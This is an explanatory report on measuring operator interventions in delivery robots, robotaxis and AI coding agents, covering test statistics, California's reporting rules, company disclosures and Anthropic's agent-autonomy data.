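A fleet exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of the three tests. The longer tests are less likely to fail a good fleet; a fleet with half the permitted rate fails the shortest test nearly four times in five. The supplier has to choose one test beforehand, because if it starts with the shortest and moves on to the next each time an event rules out a pass, a fleet at the limit passes about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5.

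The old-town fleet has run for 3,360 hours without an event, so it passes the shortest test. The same method is impractical for very rare events. These 24 robots would need about 34 years without an accident to show that they meet Leahy and colleagues' sample limit of one accident per million hours.

More seriously, the log contains only the interventions that operators made. On the earlier estimate, operators with 12 robots each catch about 3 per cent of the dangerous mistakes that robots don't detect. A fleet that made such mistakes at ten times the permitted rate would make about 30 during the test, and operators would catch about one on average. There would still be a 41 per cent chance that the log would show none of them. The clause should therefore limit all dangerous mistakes, whether or not anyone catches them, and the company has to find another way to count those that operators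 miss.

### When the assumptions fail

Software updates change the rate. If the supplier updates the driving software every ten days, each version runs for only 2,400 robot-hours, which is too short for any of the three tests. Combining versions gives more hours, but most of them come from software no longer in use. If the newest version has run for 500 hours without an event, those hours alone rule out only rates above one per 167 hours. The company could accept hours from older versions when an update changes something separate, such as the tune a robot plays on arrival. When the supplier retrains the model that steers the robot, the count should start again, because nobody can be sure which behaviour has changed.

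The intervention rate also varies with conditions, so a condition-weighted rate needs a confidence limit for each condition as well as for the total. Hard conditions make up a tenth of the old town's hours, so 3,000 robot-hours include only about 300 in hard conditions. If no events occur in those 300 hours, testers can rule out only rates above one per 100 hours in hard conditions, which is ten times the required limit.

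Events also come in clusters. Suppose a bad map sends five robots towards the same kerb one morning, and all the fleet's safety-critical events come in such groups of five. A fleet at the limit then has one group every 5,000 robot-hours on average, and 55 per cent of 3,000-hour tests contain no event at all. Testers would need about 15,000 hours to bring that figure back to 5 per cent. Running more robots at once doesn't help much if they all share the map. It is better to spread the test over more weeks and to count separate causes as well as separate events.

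### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, covers more than 9 million test miles in the 12 months to November 2025. It describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern". The reports leave out simulation, private roads, other states and anything a company does under a deployment permit, which it needs for commercial service.

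The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. One reason is that what counts as an "other concern" depends on what a company tells its drivers. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which happens every 500 miles, and the other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, which happens every 20,000 miles. The first company will report 40 times as many disengagements per mile, even though its drivers may well be safer.

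Excluding commercial service from the counts could also distort a company's trend. If a company moves its easiest routes into commercial service, it will keep testing on the hard ones, so its reported intervention rate can rise even while its cars improve.

California has now dropped the metric. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for a narrower measure, partly to avoid the burden of reporting so many takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, and some of them take effect later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must report miles travelled,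 crashes and three newer kinds of event:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car gets stuck and needs manual intervention, which can mean a person driving it away or, if it has no manual controls, a remote driver moving it.
- **Hard braking.** In the version that the department proposed in February, the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

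These measures seem better than disengagements, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether a takeover followed a malfunction or was only a precaution, and the company looks better if it was a precaution. Hard braking needs no such decision, because the car's instruments can record it. But a count of hard braking includes cars that brake properly for a child and misses a car that rolls gently through a red light. A company also can't apply the same braking threshold to other machines, because a pavement robot with a top speed of 1.7 metres per second, for example, can never slow by 3 metres per second.

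The rules also require a company to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles, first with a safety driver and then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Even with no failures, 50,000 miles would show only that the failure rate is below one per 16,700 miles. California therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

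### What robotaxi companies disclose

Neither of the department's two announcements includes a metric for how often a car asks remote staff for advice. The best-known figures on this date from November 2023, when Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC that its cars had a remote assistance session every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and that a car often opened a session before it was certain that it needed help. The two figures are consistent if sessions lasted roughly 50 seconds each, assuming an average speed of ten miles an hour. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later.

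In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Some of their letters do show what they count.

| Company | What it disclosed about frequency | What its remote staff do |
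|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No rate; about 70 staff on duty for over 4 million miles a week | Answer requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path |
| Tesla | Nothing | Give advice, nudge the car a short distance, change its route and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles an hour |
| Motional | No rate; static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
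| May Mobility | No rate; it objects that rates are not comparable | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour |
| Aurora | Frequency "varies" | Advise driverless trucks that ask for help |

Nuro and Zoox, the other two companies, gave no figure either. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's staff cannot drive its trucks remotely. An Aurora session is a smaller intervention than remote driving, Tesla's last resort, so a table of sessions per mile that included both companies would be misleading.

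Waymo argued in its letter to Senator Markey that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before anybody answers. This is a fair objection to the raw count, but it is also a reason to publish the number of requests that a person answered, or the number of answers that changed what the car did. Markey had asked for the latter, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret. Waymo also wrote that requests per mile have fallen substantially, but gave no figures.

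Outsiders can't work out the intervention rate from the number of staff. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. If they are busy 60 per cent of the time, they could give one answer for every five miles the fleet drives if each answer takes 30 seconds, or one every 19 miles if each takes two minutes. The true rate could be far lower than either, since a company needs spare staff for unusually busy days, and some of the 70 deal with collisions and the police.

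Motional's figure is the share of interactions that were about obstacles, so its fifteenfold drop does not show whether the cars need less help overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions in some period in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed at ten, the total has fallen to about 11 and the cars need much less help. If the total is still 100, the cars now need help with other things 94 times instead of ten. Motional attributes the change to better lane changes and avoidance in its letter, so real progress on obstacles is likely, but it gives no total.

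A count of sessions also doesn't show whether the help was good. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. A log of requests would show that session only as a prompt answer. The companies have measures that could catch such an error. Waymo assesses its staff on correctness and handling time, and Motional assesses its staff on whether they complete the assistance and how long they take to connect and resolve it. Neither company published the results.

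### Counting interventions in AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents have published much more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, by experience. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

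| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt Claude in more turns, where a turn is one stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops. They therefore intervene less if approvals are counted and more if interruptions are. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. It also offers two other explanations: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each step by hand.

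Anthropic grouped requests for clarification by task difficulty rather than by user experience. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of those questions may have been unnecessary.

Many interruptions had little to do with mistakes. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 per cent the user had changed the requirements. A limit on interruptions would count all of these against the agent.

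Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes this better evidence of improvement than a falling count alone. The evidence would be stronger if both figures covered the same sessions and someone other than Claude had judged which tasks succeeded.

The intervention count depends heavily on the user. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Measured as instructions per action, novices therefore intervened more than twice as often as experts using the same product. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while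 the share spent on data analysis and writing roughly doubled. Any trend in interventions over those months therefore reflects changes in the tasks as well as in the agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users had stopped reading the requests. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

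The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, planting known errors is the right kind of measurement, because it gives a catch rate. Dividing the number of errors people caught by this rate gives an estimate of the total. If users refused 14 dangerous commands in a month and caught 14 per cent of planted ones, about 100 had come up.

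The automatic check became the default on several plans that month, so approvals per session should have dropped sharply even though the agent was the same. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar check in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that the agent can often find a safer way without asking anybody. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. That figure can't be compared with the 9 per cent for Claude Code, which is the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent.

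### Why a count falls

In the delivery company's first district, operators step in eight times a day without being called. If this falls to four, the robots may be making fewer mistakes. The operators may also have learned to wait while a robot recovers on its own, as the experts did in the 2026 simulator study, or they may have stopped watching. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the software equivalent of this last case "approval fatigue". The count would be the same in all three cases, but other measurements would differ.

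| Why operators step in less | Share of staged hazards they catch | Share of interventions that were unnecessary | Near misses per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots make fewer mistakes | Same | About the same | Falls |
| Operators trust the robots more, with good reason | Same | Falls | Same |
| Operators pay less attention | Falls | About the same | Same or rises |

A change in the intervention count will usually have several causes. Operators can trust the system too much, and those who wait too long to intervene will look much like those who aren't watching. The supplier may also have changed what it records as an intervention, as one would expect from Goodhart's law when a contract depends on the count. The company should therefore keep the raw recordings and recount old months whenever a definition changes.

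### Replaying an intervention

To tell which interventions were unnecessary, the company has to estimate what would have happened without them. Suppose an operator stops a robot four metres from a kerb. An engineer can test the decision in a simulator:

1. Load the recording of the street and the exact software version, starting just before the stop.
2. Remove the operator's command and let the software drive on.
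3. Repeat this 1,000 times, with small changes in how the people nearby move and in the software's timing.
4. Count the runs in which the robot enters the road, touches somebody or passes too close.

If the robot would have entered the road in 40 of 1,000 runs without the intervention, it would probably have been fine, so the safety clause as drafted doesn't count the intervention as safety-critical. Yet the operator was right to stop the robot, because a needless stop takes only about 30 seconds and there was a 4 per cent chance of a robot in traffic. The clause needs a threshold instead of the word "probably". It could count an intervention as safety-critical if, without it, the robot would have had at least a 1 per cent chance of entering a road unsafely or hitting somebody.

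The 4 per cent estimate relies on an assumption, programmed into the simulator, about how often pedestrians step aside for a robot. A different assumption might give 1 per cent or 10, and running more simulations doesn't reduce the error from a wrong one. The company can check the assumption against recordings of what pedestrians did when nobody intervened, and it should report a range when the answer depends on the assumption.

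Replay can also repeat the robot's own mistake. If the software misidentified a mirrored shop front as open pavement, and engineers build the simulated street from what the software recognised, the simulated robot will drive through the mirror without a collision. To prevent this, a person has to label the obstacles from the original pictures, or the simulator needs data from another sensor.

Agents that work in software are easier to replay in some ways, because an engineer can copy the files and run the agent again from the same point. The agent may act differently each time, so one run isn't enough. The copy also can't include a customer who would have answered an email. A replay can't show whether a user interrupted because the agent was wrong or because the user wanted something else, so the program should ask the user for the reason when the interruption happens.

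The same technique works for the operator's answers. May Mobility wrote in its letter that it looks for remote sessions that staff could have handled better and turns them into training simulations.

Replaying interventions does not reveal the dangerous moments when nobody intervened. Finding those by watching random recordings is slow. If dangerous mistakes happen once per 1,000 robot-hours, a reviewer would have to watch 1,000 hours, on average, to see one. Near misses are more common, and software can pick out likely ones, such as sudden stops, bumps against a kerb and people passing very close.

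The company can then estimate how many near misses neither the software nor the operators caught. Suppose that in one month operators stepped in on nine near misses and the software flagged 90, including three of those nine. The operators caught three of the software's 90, or one in 30. If they caught the same share of all near misses, there were 9 × 30 = 270 in total. Together, the operators and the software caught 96, so neither caught the other 174 or so.

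Biologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that a near miss on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. But operators and software will both notice the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate is also very rough because only three near misses are on both lists. Several months of data would improve it.

### What to report beside the rate

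The company could ask for four measures besides the number of calls: missed requests, needless requests, operator time per call, and the outcome, meaning whether the operator's answer was right and whether the work got done.

Here is invented data for two months in the old town, each with 7,200 robot-hours. Testers staged 300 situations a month in which a robot should call, and reviewers replayed a random sample of 200 real calls.

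| Measure | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6,900 | 4,800 |
| Calls per robot-hour | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Missed requests, in staged situations | 6 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Needless requests, in sampled calls | 50 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Wrong answers by operators, in sampled calls | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Deliveries per robot-hour | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average operator time per call | 2.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

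Judged by call rate alone, the fleet did very well in June. It met its ceiling of one call per robot-hour in both May and June, and there were enough calls that the upper confidence limit is also below the ceiling. If the calls were independent, that limit would be 0.98 for May.

The other rows show one improvement, a fall in needless calls from about 1,725 to 480. But needed calls also fell, from about 5,175 to 4,320, and the share of missed requests rose from 2 to 7 per cent. The supplier most likely raised the threshold at which a robot asks for help, which would have removed many needless calls and some needed ones. The supplier may also have improved the robots. Replaying the same recorded situations through both versions of the software would help to separate the two effects.

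Missed requests need their own limit, and the staged situations have to include dangerous ones. Six misses in 300 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4 per cent. That might be tolerable for robots stuck behind skips, but not for robots at dead traffic lights, where the company would want a separate and much longer series of trials.

The average call now exceeds the three minutes that the old-town requirement allows, because only the hard calls remain after the quick, pointless ones were eliminated. Operator time per robot-hour nevertheless fell by 18 per cent, from 2.8 minutes to 2.3. The company would do better to replace the limit on the average call with a limit of three minutes of operator time per robot-hour, which allows the same workload as the original two clauses and doesn't penalise a supplier for eliminating easy calls.
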